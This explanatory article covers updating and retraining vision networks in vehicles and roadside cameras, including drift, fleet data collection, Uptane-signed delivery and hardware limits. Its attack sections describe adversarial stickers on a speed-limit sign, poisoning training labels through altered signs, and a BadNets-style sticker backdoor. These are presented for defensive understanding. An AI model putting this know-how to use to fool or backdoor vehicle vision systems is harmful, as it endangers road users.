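# Updating, retraining and securing vision systems in vehicles and roadside infrastructure

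## Which vision systems are meant, and how long do they stay in service?

A vision system is a camera, a computer and a neural network that together detect or classify things in images. In cars, vision systems warn of pedestrians, keep the vehicle in its lane and recognise road signs. At the roadside, they record number plates and speeding, and detect vehicles waiting at a red light. The maker trains the neural network and installs it before selling the product. A car sold in 2026 may well still be on the road in the 2040s. Whether its network changes in that time depends on radio links, chips, testing budgets and the law of the country where the car is driven.

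A chip processes the camera's images, often several dozen per second in a car. It runs the neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose outcome depends on the network's weights. The weights are numbers, usually millions of them, that training sets and nobody writes by hand. Ordinary software prepares the images for the network, checks its outputs and passes them on. Engineers write this software line by line and can read it.

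Training is a search for good weights. Engineers collect images x with correct labels y, and define a loss that grows as the network's output f(x; w) departs from the label. A program then adjusts the weights w in small steps to make the average loss over the whole collection small:

w* = the w that minimises (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The search needs large computers and a large store of labelled images. Running the network takes far less computation because the chip only calculates f(x; w*) for each new image and does not change w*. Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist also distinguish a training phase from a deployment phase in *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*. They note that makers train driving systems offline, so a car cannot relearn from the situation it is in.

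### One speed-limit sign, from image to cruise control

Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h approaches a 50 km/h sign that is 60 centimetres wide. At 60 metres, the sign is about 20 pixels wide in a camera image that is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 50 degrees of the road. At 15 metres, it is about 80 pixels wide. The camera's electronics correct the image's exposure, noise and colour before a detection network marks the regions that probably contain a sign. A classification network (sometimes a later stage of the same network) then scores each region for every type of sign on its list.

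A standard formula turns the scores z into shares that add up to one. The share for sign type k is e^(zₖ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all types. If "50" scores 4, "80" scores 2, "30" scores 1 and each of a few dozen other types scores −5 or lower, the shares of the first three are roughly 84%, 11% and 4%.

At 80 km/h the car takes about 2.7 seconds to cover those 60 metres. A camera taking 30 images a second captures about 80 in that time, and the software combines the results from them. It may also compare the combined result with a stored map, and it has to discard signs that do not apply, such as one for an exit lane or a sticker on the back of a lorry. The software then sends a message over the car's internal wiring to the dashboard, which displays a 50. In some cars the cruise control adopts the new speed automatically, while in others it waits for the driver to confirm. This function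 is called traffic sign recognition. It is one of many classed as driver assistance because a human remains responsible for driving.

The other kinds of vision system work in much the same way and differ mainly in what happens after the network produces its output.

| Kind | Task of the network | Possible result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Detects lanes, road users and signs while a human drives | A false or missing warning, needless braking, a wrong set speed |
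| Automated driving | Detects the same things, often alongside radar or laser sensors, while software drives | The vehicle acts on the error with no driver watching |
| Number-plate readers | Find the plate in an image and turn it into text | Police stop the wrong car, or a wanted car passes |
| Speed cameras | Identify the vehicle and plate that belong to a speed measurement, usually from radar, laser or timing between two points | A penalty notice goes to the wrong owner |
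| Traffic-signal detection cameras | Detect vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians in set zones at a junction | A waiting cyclist gets no green light |

Older plate readers and detection cameras often use hand-written rules to find edges and shapes instead of a neural network, so retraining mainly concerns newer devices.

### How long the equipment lasts

The average car in the United States is now 13 years old, which a Toyota executive called an all-time record in December 2026 (Kirchner, 2026, *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity*). The average was 10.4 years in 2008, 11.4 in 2014, 12.1 in 2021, 12.8 in 2025 and 13 at the start of 2026, according to figures from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported by 헤럴드경제 미주판, the US edition of a Korean business daily, in *“새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026). The article attributes the rise to expensive new cars, high loan rates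 and better durability. Autosphere's *Average Vehicle Age Hits Historic Record of 12.9 Years* cites a trade association's yearbook that gives the latest average as 12.9 years, but the difference is too small to matter here.

Europe's cars are nearly as old. ACEA's *Vehicles on European Roads* (2026), a statistical report from the European carmakers' association, gives an average age of 12.7 years for the European Union's 256 million cars in 2024. National averages range from 8.2 years in Luxembourg to 17.8 in Greece. Vans average 12.9 years, trucks 14 and buses 12.2. Adding up ACEA's country tables, which lack an age breakdown for Bulgaria, shows that about 58% of the cars were more than ten years old.

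Average age understates how long a car lasts, because it counts every car partway through its life. The scrappage rate, the share of vehicles that leave the road each year, is a better guide. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) puts the United States rate at a steady 4.5% of 289 million vehicles, or about 13 million a year, against a little over 16 million new registrations. In a fleet of constant size, the average time in service equals the number of vehicles divided by the number that enter or leave each year. Because the American fleet is growing, dividing by new registrations gives about 18 years and dividing by scrapped vehicles gives about 22, which is a plausible range for the average. Scrapping has also slowed. aftermarket MATTERS's *Low vehicle scrappage rates to fuel aftermarket growth* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Lang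 Marketing that rates between 2015 and 2025 averaged about one-fifth lower than in the previous 15 years.

ACEA's tables do not include a scrappage rate, but they allow a rough estimate. Outside Bulgaria, the EU fleet grew by 3.5 million cars in 2024 and included 10.1 million cars from that year, so about 6.6 million older cars must have left it, or 2.6% of the previous year's fleet. This figure is not comparable with the American one because it counts exported cars as gone, used cars from outside the EU offset some of the departures, and registers still include cars that nobody drives.

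Changes to a vehicle register can alter a fleet's official average age, as they did in Finland. In 2025 the Finnish transport agency removed about 105,000 cars and vans that had gone years without an inspection or a tax payment, as Salkunrakentaja's *Suomalaiset ajavat yhä vanhoilla autoilla* (2026) reports. Their average age was 35, and removing them alone lowered the official average age of Finnish cars from 13.9 years to 13.2. The cars that Finns scrapped that year were 23 years old on average, according to the same article. Finland's fleet is older than most, but its average scrapping age is just above the American range.

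These figures describe the age of vehicles, not of their vision systems. A 13-year-old car dates from about 2013, before neural networks were common in production cars, and many cars of that age have no forward camera. The figures are more useful as a forecast of how long the cars that do have one will stay in use. Some of those cars are already among the vehicles aged 6 to 14 years, of which S&P Global Mobility counted more than 110 million in the United States in 2024. That age group made up nearly 38% of the fleet, and S&P expected its share to reach about 40% by 2028.

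Roadside cameras are not publicly registered as cars are, so their real ages are harder to establish. Road authorities and police forces work with a planned life instead. A common rule of thumb for traffic electronics is about ten years, and the poles and cabinets last longer. Actual service life can differ from the plan, because some authorities replace cameras early when a contract ends and others keep them running until spare parts run out.

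Chips and vision models are superseded much faster than vehicles and roadside equipment are replaced. Tesla, which designs its own driver-assistance computers, began fitting its third generation in 2019 and its fourth in 2023. YOLO, a widely used family of object-detection networks, first appeared in 2015, and its eighth numbered version came out in January 2023. A car that lasts 20 years would outlive about five generations of chip at Tesla's interval, and far more generations of network. An old network can still classify the signs it classified correctly before a newer one came out, and a research release needs much more work to become a tested product. But a maker that wants to run newer networks in old cars has to fit them onto old chips, which is not always possible.

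A better vision system that came only with new cars would take a long time to spread, because it could spread no faster than those cars were sold. Battery-electric cars illustrate the lag. According to ACEA, they made up almost 17% of new EU registrations in 2025, but 2.3% of the cars on the road.

### Why an unchanged model can get worse

Barring hardware faults, a network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same image in its twelfth year as in its first. Its error rate can still rise, because the images it receives change or because the correct labels for them change. Engineers call this drift, meaning that the joint distribution of images and labels, P(x, y), is no longer the one the network was trained on.

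One source of change is the objects that vision systems must recognise. Rental electric scooters spread through many cities from about 2018, so a network trained on images from 2016 had few or no examples of people riding them in traffic. The United Kingdom introduced number plates with a green band for zero-emission cars in December 2020, so a plate reader trained before then had no examples of them. Road authorities also redesign signs, or replace painted ones with illuminated panels that flicker on camera.

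Where a vision system is used matters as much as how long it stays in service. Bergler and colleagues give the example of a system trained only on city traffic and then used in the countryside, where animals and fallen trees also count as obstacles. Similarly, the network in a used car that is taken to another country has to recognise unfamiliar road signs.

The camera also ages. Grit pits the windscreen, plastic covers turn cloudy, single pixels on the sensor fail, and a replacement windscreen can leave the camera pointing in a slightly different direction. At the roadside, the infrared lamps that light number plates at night grow dimmer. Each of these changes makes the images less like those used in training, even when the street has not changed.

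Sometimes a change in the law alters what a scene means without altering how it looks. In September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on most streets with street lights from 30 to 20 miles per hour, but lit streets without speed signs looked the same as before. Retraining the vision system would be the wrong fix, because the limit for such a street comes from a map or a written rule in the surrounding software.

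How much accuracy a real system loses per year is harder to say. Bergler and colleagues state that drift appears especially in systems that have been in the field for a long time without retraining, but their own experiment concerns a way of detecting it. The method, SafeML, compares the statistics of the training images with those of the images a system meets later. For each class of object it computes a curve F(v), the share of values at or below v, once for each set of images. It then measures the gap between the two curves. The simplest of the five measures they tried is the largest vertical gap:

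D = max over v of |F_training(v) − F_field(v)|

A large D is a sign that the network may not handle the new images well, and it can be calculated without anyone labeling them. The researchers cropped objects of 23 classes from NuImages, a public collection of 93,000 annotated driving scenes, and trained AlexNet, an older network design, to classify them. Accuracy on the test images averaged 91%, but was only 76% for movable barriers, a class that includes objects of very different shapes. Classes with lower accuracy also tended to stand out in the distance measures.

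That is some evidence that such a monitor could work in a car. The test could not show decline with age, because its images were split at random from the same collection and were no newer than the rest. The method was too slow for real-time use, and the researchers had not decided how large a gap should trigger a warning.

### Attacks, and three separate reasons to update

Unlike drift, which nobody intends, an adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a neural network misclassifies it. In the usual mathematical form, an attacker looks for a change δ to an image x, no larger than some limit ε, such that the network f gives x + δ a wrong label although a person would still label it correctly. A physical attack makes the change in the physical world rather than in the image file.

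Suppose someone puts a patterned sticker on the speed-limit sign from the earlier example. Drivers still read 50, but the pattern raises the network's score for "80" from 2 to 5, above the 4 for "50", so the dashboard displays 80. The attacker has not touched the car or its software. To work on the road, the sticker has to keep its effect as distance, angle and light change, and in enough of the 80 camera images described earlier to get past the checks that follow. Experiments are needed to determine whether published attacks can do this against cars that people own.

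Owners, makers and regulators can therefore want an update for different reasons. One is to improve performance, for example by missing fewer cyclists or handling a new sign correctly. This usually takes new weights, trained on more or newer images. Another is to fix a flaw in ordinary code that lets an outsider into the device. Bergler and colleagues mention cases in which people gained control of vehicles by manipulating the infotainment system, the computer behind the central screen. Programmers repair such flaws by changing the code, and the weights can stay as they are.

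Resisting attack is a separate need, which requires training the network's weights to withstand altered inputs or adding checks around the network. Fixing every known vulnerability in a car's radio software does not make a sticker on a road sign any less effective at fooling the network, and a network that detects more cyclists may be no harder to fool.

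## How does a retrained model reach an installed camera?

A retrained network reaches a car as a file of new weights, usually bundled with the software that runs them. To produce it, engineers collect images that the old network handled badly, label them, train a new network, convert it for the car's chip and test it. The carmaker or its supplier then signs the file and sends it to a few vehicles, and later to the rest. A research group can complete this process in hours, but for a production car it involves several companies, any of which can stop it.

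### Choosing and labelling the images

A camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 in an hour, and most of them show things the network already handles well. Carmakers therefore try to have the car pick out the useful images. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent, describes one way to do this. Tesla filed the application in 2019, when Andrej Karpathy was its director of AI, and the European Patent Office granted the patent in May 2025.

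Suppose the network often fails to recognise tunnel exits. Engineers gather perhaps a hundred or a thousand images, some with tunnel exits and some without, and use them to train a small extra classifier, the trigger. The trigger needs little computing power because it uses numbers that the car's main network has already calculated in one of its inner layers. Tesla sends the trigger to the cars by radio, and the trigger then scores each new image. The car keeps an image if the score passes a threshold and other conditions hold, such as that the car has kept no other image in the past 30 minutes, or that a driving function has just switched off. It then uploads the image with the location, time, speed and steering angle. People review and annotate the uploads, and engineers add them to the existing collection and train a new network.

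Since a trigger doesn't affect how the car drives, Tesla can send out new triggers far more often than new driving software. In Karpathy's example, a trigger for cobbled streets starts returning images within minutes.

Press accounts from 2021 are consistent with the patent, though a patent alone doesn't show what a company does. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reported that Tesla had 221 hand-written triggers running in a fleet of about a million cars. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, described Tesla's "shadow mode", in which a network makes predictions during a drive without controlling the car. Tesla logged the network's mistakes, and its engineers collected about a million ten-second clips from such cases.

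Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, searches its driving logs after the driving is done. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes "Critic" models that look for unusual or badly handled scenes. According to Waymo's conference slides from 2026, its main challenges include finding the most valuable data and shortening the delay before new driving data reaches the next model.

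*Crowd-sourced machine learning model update through connected vehicles* (2023) proposes that cars upload only data on which the model performs below a set level. Servers at the edge of the mobile network would anonymise the data. But a car has no correct labels to measure the model's performance against, so it needs indirect evidence of an error, such as the driver braking when the model has detected nothing. If the model reads an altered 50 speed-limit sign as 80 with high confidence, there may be no such evidence, and images of a successful attack may never reach the engineers. Cars without a data connection send nothing, so the collected data over-represents newer cars and their cameras.

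Labelling used to be the slowest step. According to CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla's AI Day* (2021), Tesla said in its presentation that it had collected and automatically labelled 10,000 clips within a week, a job that would have taken people several months. Automatic labelling in a data centre can use much larger networks than recognition in the car, and it does not have to run in real time. It can also use later images. Once a sign is 80 pixels wide and easy to read, software can copy its label back to earlier images in which the sign was 20 pixels wide.

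### AdaptAV: retraining without human labels

Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues tried to automate the whole loop in *AdaptAV*. Their vehicle runs a small, fast network and sends its camera images to a rented cloud computer. A large network there, which the researchers call the oracle, labels the images, and the small network trains on those labels. The training formula from the previous section still applies, with the oracle's output replacing the human label yᵢ.

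The two networks differ greatly in size and accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy as average precision, which combines precision (the share of reported objects that are there) with recall (the share of real objects that the network finds) across all confidence thresholds. They trained both networks on 35,712 images from a public Waymo collection and tested them on another 3,968.

| | Oracle (Faster R-CNN) | Network in the vehicle (SSD-MobileNet) |
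|---|---|---|
| Weights | 41.1 million | 3.2 million |
| File size | 162 MB | 28 MB |
| Time per image on the vehicle's computer | 130 ms | 5 ms |
| Average precision, all classes | 52% | 23% |
| Average precision, people | 45% | 17% |
| Average precision, signs | 48% | 9% |

At 30 images a second, a computer has 33 milliseconds to process each image, so the oracle is about four times too slow for the vehicle. Uploading is also a bottleneck, because uncompressed video from one full-HD camera would need a link of about 1.4 gigabits per second. The vehicle therefore compresses its images into ordinary video before uploading them, which reduced one collection from 286 gigabytes to 4.2.

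For the main test, the researchers fed the system 39,973 images from BDD100K, a different public collection, as if a car were recording them. They kept a tenth for validation and split the rest into four batches of about 9,000. After each batch, the retrained network replaced the old one. Average precision for cars rose from 0.6% to nearly 60%.

That gain probably overstates the method's benefit. The same network had scored 49% for cars on the Waymo images, and a fall to 0.6% on another set of American street scenes is suspiciously steep. A single pass through the new images recovered much of the loss. A difference in image format or labelling conventions could explain part of the fall, in which case a car in service would gain much less.

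The choice of training images also mattered. Training on every image made the network memorise scenes. Taking one image at regular intervals helped, and taking the image with the most objects in each interval helped more. Keeping only the images in which an object appeared or vanished worked best, because it avoided collecting many near-identical images of, for example, a car waiting at a red light.

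Zhu and colleagues also fitted the system to a small driverless shuttle, about one metre by two. It recorded roughly 14,000 images, or a quarter of an hour of video, and the network's error measure fell over four rounds of retraining. Ten passes through one batch took 178 seconds in the cloud. The shuttle's computer could run the old and new networks side by side, which added about a third of a millisecond per image.

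The experiment shows that the computing takes little time and few resources, but it leaves out most of what makes the route slow for a carmaker. Zhu and colleagues used one vehicle and describe no safety test between retraining and installation. Their small network also inherits the oracle's mistakes, and an average precision of 48% for signs means there are many.

### Why one retrained network becomes several products

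Waymo trains its onboard networks in a similar way, by distillation. It uses large "teacher" models to train smaller "student" models that are fast enough for the car (Waymo, 2025). Waymo says it uses the student models to save onboard computing power (Waymo, 2026).

Even a small network must be converted after training before it can run on a chip. A program called a compiler translates it into instructions for that particular chip, including which calculations run in parallel and where numbers are stored in memory. Engineers often also quantize the weights, rounding them so that 0.4137 might become 0.41. Two chips can therefore produce slightly different scores from the same image. This rarely matters when "50" scores 4 and "80" scores 2, but rounding can reverse the result when the scores are 2.02 and 2.00.

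A carmaker with three generations of chip on the road, two camera models and two sets of regional road signs may need 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of one retrained network. Each version needs its own conversion and at least some tests of its own. If this work costs €2 million per version, it comes to €2 per car for a version that goes into a million cars, but €40 per car for an old version left in 50,000 cars, which bring in no new sales. A carmaker may therefore find it uneconomic to offer even a good retrained network to its oldest cars.

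In *The Need for Location-based Machine Learning Models for Level 5 Automated Vehicles*, Madala and Do propose deliberately adding versions, with a separate model for each region. In their example, cars in Minnesota crash in March snow while cars in Arizona have no snow. A maker with one model for the whole country must show that the corrected version is safe everywhere, whereas a maker with regional models has to update and check only Minnesota's. However, regional models mean more versions to maintain, and a car that crosses a regional border has to fetch another model. Madala and Do's supporting test was very small. In 100 images from two collections, they found one type of scene, a covered pavement that hid pedestrians, in only one collection.

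### Testing, release and return to the old version

The maker then has to check whether the new network is better and whether it has introduced new errors. Madala and Do describe engineers retraining a sign-recognition network to read one new sign. The engineers must check that it still reads the old signs, that it runs properly on the car's hardware, and that a second network, which detects wrong-way driving from signs and road markings, still works with its output.

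Tests usually start with stored images and move on to simulation and test vehicles. Waymo (2026) reports that its driving software drives billions of miles in simulation before it encounters the same situations on public roads. Waymo's cars also have a separate safety layer that checks every path the main model generates, which gives some protection against errors the tests missed.

Release normally happens in stages. The deployment guide for Uptane, a public security standard for vehicle updates, recommends that carmakers install new software on reserved vehicles before offering it to customers. A carmaker can then widen the release step by step. Suppose a new network makes a car brake needlessly once every 100,000 kilometres, and the first group is 1,000 cars that each travel 40 kilometres a day. In a week they cover 280,000 kilometres, so the carmaker should expect 2.8 such events, and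 the chance of seeing none is e^(−2.8), or about 6%. If the fault is ten times rarer, that chance rises to about 76%.

Installation can fail, for instance because the battery runs down. Uptane's standard suggests waiting until the car is in a safe state, such as parked, and keeping a backup of the working software. Some control units have too little storage for two versions and overwrite the old one during the download, so they should first save a copy of it elsewhere in the car.

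To return a whole fleet to an older version, the carmaker has to sign the old file again as if it were a new release, using keys that it keeps off the network. This is necessary because a well-protected car rejects older software, so that an attacker can't reinstall a version with a known flaw. Reversing an update to a vision system can also bring back an old weakness, such as being fooled by a sticker that the withdrawn network resisted.

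### Who can stop an update

Responsibility for a retrained model is easiest to trace when one company does most of the work. Tesla designs its driver-assistance computer, trains the networks and sells the cars. Many other carmakers buy a camera system from a supplier. Mobileye, for example, sells chips with the vision software that runs on them, so a carmaker that uses them generally depends on Mobileye for a retrained network.

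| Party | What it controls | What happens if it refuses or stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The compiler and low-level software for the chip | Engineers may be unable to convert newer networks for it |
| Camera supplier | The weights, the training data and often a signing key | The carmaker has no new file to release |
| Carmaker | Final tests, update servers and the decision to release | The finished file stays on the server |
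| Mobile network operator | The radio link | The car needs Wi-Fi or a workshop visit |
| Owner | Wi-Fi, any paid data plan and often consent to install | That car keeps the old network |

An authority may also have to approve the change before the carmaker can release it. An owner's refusal affects one car, while a supplier that closes a product line can end updates for every model that uses its camera, including those from competing carmakers. The last row of the table doesn't apply to Waymo because it operates its own fleet.

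An update can fail even if no one refuses it. Uptane's standard lists ordinary obstacles, such as data plans that are too small, vehicles that stay offline for long periods, control units with too little memory, and carmakers unwilling to pay for security hardware. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research, adds that carmakers, suppliers, telecom operators and cloud companies may use different security protocols, and that a single compromised update could reach millions of vehicles at once.

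### How Uptane protects the delivery

Uptane dates from 2016, and its use has grown since, according to *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024). *Cybersecurity in Automotive OTA Update Systems and Automotive Software Stores* (Kurumbudel, 2026) calls it widely adopted, and *zk-ScalHard* (2026) describes it as the current industry standard.

It builds on two basic tools. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, while anyone with the matching public key can check it. With a single signing key, a thief who stole that key could send any software to every car. Uptane therefore divides the work among four signing roles:

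- The Root role states which public keys the car should trust for all the roles, and replaces them when necessary.
- The Targets role signs the description of each file: its name, size and hash, and usually the hardware it fits.
- The Snapshot role signs a list of which descriptions belong together at one moment.
- The Timestamp role signs a short notice of what the newest list is.

Uptane also keeps two separate repositories. The Image repository holds the software and changes rarely, so people can sign its file descriptions with keys that stay offline. The Director repository automatically sends each car instructions on what to install.

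When a camera supplier finishes a new sign-recognition network, it signs the file's description, and the carmaker checks the file and places it in the Image repository. When a car next connects, its main update computer sends the Director a signed list of the software on each of its control units. The Director compares the list with its own records, selects the right version for that camera and signs an instruction for that one car. The car downloads the instruction and the supplier's description and installs the file only if the two agree. An attacker who controls only the Director can choose among genuine files but cannot add a malicious one, because the Image repository has no matching signature for it.

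Attackers can also do harm with genuine software by sending it at the wrong time or in the wrong combination. In a rollback attack, they send an old version with a known flaw. The car compares version numbers and refuses anything older than what it has. In a mix-and-match attack, they combine files that do not work together, such as a camera network that reports a new type of sign and cruise-control software that cannot handle it. The car can detect the mismatch using the Snapshot list.

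In a freeze attack, an attacker keeps sending the car the same old notice so that it never learns of a newer release. Uptane counters this with expiry dates, and the Director's notices should expire after about a day. This works only if the car has the right time, and Uptane's deployment guide advises against taking it from GPS, whose civilian signals are easy to fake. An expired notice only reveals the problem, and the car still gets no update if the attacker keeps blocking the connection.

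These protections are weaker in simple control units that can check only one signature. Such a unit relies on the Director's instruction alone, so someone with the Director's key and access to the car's internal wiring could make it install malicious software. A camera computer that runs neural networks should be powerful enough to do all the checks, but the carmaker has to build them in.

*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) cites a symbolic proof of Uptane 2.0 by Boureanu, along with work that verified parts of the code on a small test computer. A proof of the design does not rule out mistakes in a particular carmaker's version of it. Checking signatures also takes computing power on the server. *zk-ScalHard* points out that for a car with 100 control units, the Director has to verify 100 signatures each time the car reports. For a million such cars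 reporting daily, that makes 100 million signatures a day.

### Signing keys that have to last as long as the car

If a car stays in use for 20 years, someone must hold valid keys for it throughout. In that time people leave companies, suppliers close and thieves steal keys. Uptane's deployment guide recommends that several people share the most important power, which is authorising replacement keys. If eight administrators each hold a Root key, at least five should have to sign. One stolen key is then not enough to authorise anything, and the company can lose three keys and still replace them. If it loses a fourth, the remaining administrators can no longer authorise replacements, and the carmaker would have to renew the trusted keys in each car by some other route.

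Signing keys can change during a car's life. Each new Root file must carry enough signatures from the old keys and enough from the new ones, which links every version to the one before. A car that has been offline for six years goes through the missing versions in order, up to the current one. The carmaker must therefore keep every old Root file available for as long as such cars exist. Control units that check only one signature cannot securely change keys by themselves and need a new software image to do so.

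If attackers steal a supplier's key, Uptane's guide recommends updating the affected vehicles by hand, typically at a dealership, because the carmaker cannot be sure over a wireless connection who controls a compromised unit. If the carmaker's own main keys leak, the same advice applies to every vehicle, so replacing the keys would resemble a recall.

The signature methods may also become insecure. Most rely on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve, which would let an attacker forge signatures without stealing a key. The United States standards institute NIST published its first replacements in 2024. Kuntegowda (2026), in *Quantum Meets Agile*, expects today's cars to remain in use long after quantum computers become practical, and proposes designs that let a maker change the signature method later. In her tests, the designs added little overhead. No one knows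 when such a computer will arrive, but retrofitting a new method is hard where a chip uses one fixed at the factory to check the first software it runs.

### False data in the training set

A valid signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the network inside works well. Uptane's scope explicitly excludes malicious content in trusted packages and attacks on the systems that build them. Two extensions, in-toto and Scudo, add supply-chain checks that can help establish that the right people carried out the right steps, but a misleading photograph can get through even if every step is done correctly.

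Corrupting a model through its training data is called poisoning. An attacker could take over a car's computer and upload forged images, or tamper with labels at the company that produces them. Altering a road sign may also work, without hacking any device. Uncompromised cars will photograph the sign as they pass, and if the labelling software misreads it, a genuine image enters the training data with the wrong label.

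A few mislabelled images can be enough to teach a network a hidden rule, called a backdoor. Suppose 100 of a million training images show a 50 sign with a certain sticker and are labelled "80". They make up 0.01% of the images and barely affect the average loss. But no other image shows that sticker, so no correct label conflicts with theirs. The network can learn to read signs with the sticker as 80 and still read ordinary signs correctly.

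In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network with a backdoor that made it classify American stop signs as speed limits when a particular sticker was present. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network for Swedish signs, where the sticker lowered accuracy by 25% on average. The attackers in this experiment controlled the training. Someone who controls only a few cars would have a harder task, because the attack would work only if the carmaker's software selected their images and then accepted or produced the wrong labels. The experiment does not show how easily someone could plant a backdoor through a fleet.

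AdaptAV has an obvious weakness because it treats the oracle's output as correct and nobody reviews it. Zhu and colleagues encrypted the uploads and stored data to keep outsiders from reading or changing them, but they did not test what happens when the vehicle itself sends manipulated images.

Limiting how often each car can send images restricts how many false ones it can contribute. The limit in Karpathy's patent of one image every 30 minutes would hold a single car to 48 a day for each trigger. This does little against an altered sign on a busy road, which hundreds of cars may photograph. Comparing new images with older ones from the same place helps in that case, as does capping the number from any one location. Strict anonymisation makes both checks harder because they need location data, and it makes false images harder to trace because that requires the identity of the car.

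Engineers can also have people review a sample of the labels, or search the network's inner layers for odd groups among images with the same label. A separate test collection that excludes fleet uploads can reveal a general loss of accuracy, but not a backdoor unless it happens to contain the sticker that triggers it. If the engineers find poisoned images, they can delete them and train again from a clean version of the collection, provided they kept one. They then have to convert, test, sign and release the corrected network again for every chip in the fleet.

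## Why can old hardware not always run a new model?

An older car can use a new network only if its computer can run that network fast enough. This depends on how many calculations the computer can do per second, how much memory it has, how quickly it can read that memory and how much heat it can shed. Any one of these limits can rule a network out. An over-the-air update cannot add memory or processing hardware, so either engineers have to shrink the network or the car needs a new computer.

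### Arithmetic, memory, bandwidth and heat

Suppose a network needs 500 billion multiplications per image. At 30 images a second, one camera requires 15 trillion multiplications a second and eight cameras require 120 trillion. A chip rated at 50 trillion could serve at most three cameras, and probably fewer in practice, because its circuits sit idle whenever data arrives late.

Memory size limits how many weights the computer can hold. Two billion 8-bit (one-byte) weights take up 2 gigabytes. The same memory must also hold the operating system, recent images, intermediate results and any other networks the car runs. Loading a network piece by piece from slower storage would take too long for driving.

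Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from its memory each second. The chip itself can hold only a small part of a large network, often tens of megabytes. The remaining weights are stored in separate memory chips, and the computer has to fetch them again for every image. Reading 2 GB of weights 30 times a second requires a bandwidth of 60 GB/s.

An older chip with one eighth of that bandwidth can read 7.5 GB/s. It could run a 0.25 GB network at the full rate, or the 2 GB network fewer than four times a second. At 80 km/h, a car travels about 0.7 metres between images at the full rate and about 6 metres at the lower rate. Engineers can save some bandwidth by processing images from several cameras together, so the chip reads each weight once for all of them.

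A simple formula combines arithmetic and bandwidth. If a network needs N multiplications and W bytes of weights per image, and the chip performs C multiplications and reads B bytes per second, the time per image is roughly

t ≈ max(N/C, W/B)

On a chip that can do 50 trillion multiplications and read 60 GB from memory each second, the arithmetic for the network above takes 10 milliseconds and the reading takes 33. Doubling the number of multipliers would leave the total at 33 milliseconds. A chip's advertised number of operations per second is therefore a poor guide to whether it can run a given network.

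Running a neural network produces heat. Many driver-assistance cameras have their computer in the same small case, behind a windscreen in full sun and without a fan. A chip that gets too hot lowers its clock rate to avoid damage. If it halves the rate, a network limited by arithmetic takes 60 milliseconds instead of 30, and the car can use only every second image. Larger computers elsewhere in the car can have liquid cooling, but its capacity is also fixed. Electricity use matters less. At an average of 50 km/h, a 100-watt computer uses 2 watt-hours per kilometre, about 1% of what an electric car typically needs to drive that far.

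A newer network may also need operations for which the old chip has no fast circuit, because engineers designed the chip around the networks common at the time. The car's general-purpose processor then has to do those operations, usually much more slowly.

### Shrinking the network

Quantization, which the previous section mentioned as a step in converting a network, stores each weight with fewer bits. A program divides the weight w by a step size s and rounds the result to a whole number q:

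q = round(w / s)

The chip stores q and later multiplies it by s to recover an approximate weight. With 8 bits, q runs from −127 to 127. If all weights lie between −1 and 1, the step s is 1/127, or about 0.008, and rounding changes a weight by at most 0.004. With 4 bits, q runs from −7 to 7, the step is about 0.14, and the largest change is 0.07. A weight of 0.4137 becomes 0.417 with 8 bits and 0.429 with 4 bits.

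Storing two billion weights takes 8 GB at 32 bits each, 2 GB at 8 bits and 1 GB at 4 bits. The required bandwidth falls proportionally, from 240 GB/s to 60 GB/s and then 30 GB/s. The saving in arithmetic depends on the chip. A chip that can only multiply 8-bit numbers has to expand 4-bit weights before using them.

The loss in accuracy depends on the network and on how carefully engineers convert it. With 8 bits, common image networks often lose less than one percentage point. With 4 bits the loss tends to be larger, and engineers usually continue the training with the rounding included so that the weights adapt to it. One outlying weight can increase the loss. If it is 8 and the others lie between −1 and 1, the rounding step becomes eight times as coarse for every weight that shares it. Separate step sizes for small groups of weights reduce this problem.

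Even a drop in accuracy of half a percentage point means 5,000 more misread signs in every million. These errors can cluster in rare sign types or in distant, blurred images, where the model's scores were already close. Average accuracy over all images would hardly show this clustering.

Distillation, the teacher-and-student training that Waymo uses, gives the small network more to learn from than ordinary labels do. For the speed-limit sign in the first section, an ordinary label contains only the answer "50". The teacher's output contains shares of 84% for "50", 11% for "80" and 4% for "30", which also tell the student which signs look alike. If pₖ is the teacher's share for sign type k and qₖ the student's, training can minimise

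loss = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

This loss is smallest when the two sets of shares agree. Engineers often add the ordinary loss on correct labels to offset the teacher's mistakes.

A student network with a tenth as many weights as its teacher needs about a tenth of the memory and bandwidth, but it has less capacity to represent unusual cases. Zhu and colleagues trained both AdaptAV networks on the same human labels before distillation began, so the accuracy gap between the two does not measure the accuracy lost through distillation. To measure that loss for a particular car, a maker has to test the teacher and the student on the same images, including rare ones.

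### Tesla's Hardware 3

Tesla announced in October 2016 that all its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. It sold a software package called Full Self-Driving (FSD), at prices that later reached $15,000, according to Quartz. FSD in customers' cars is still a driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a human has to watch the road. Tesla calls the version that would not need a human to watch "unsupervised".

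The computers in the 2016 cars proved too weak. In 2020 and 2021, Tesla offered to install its third-generation computer, Hardware 3, in older cars. Some customers who had bought FSD outright got it free, while subscribers could pay $1,000, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. Tesla put Hardware 3 in new cars from 2019 until early 2023, when it began switching to Hardware 4, or AI4. About 4 million cars have Hardware 3.

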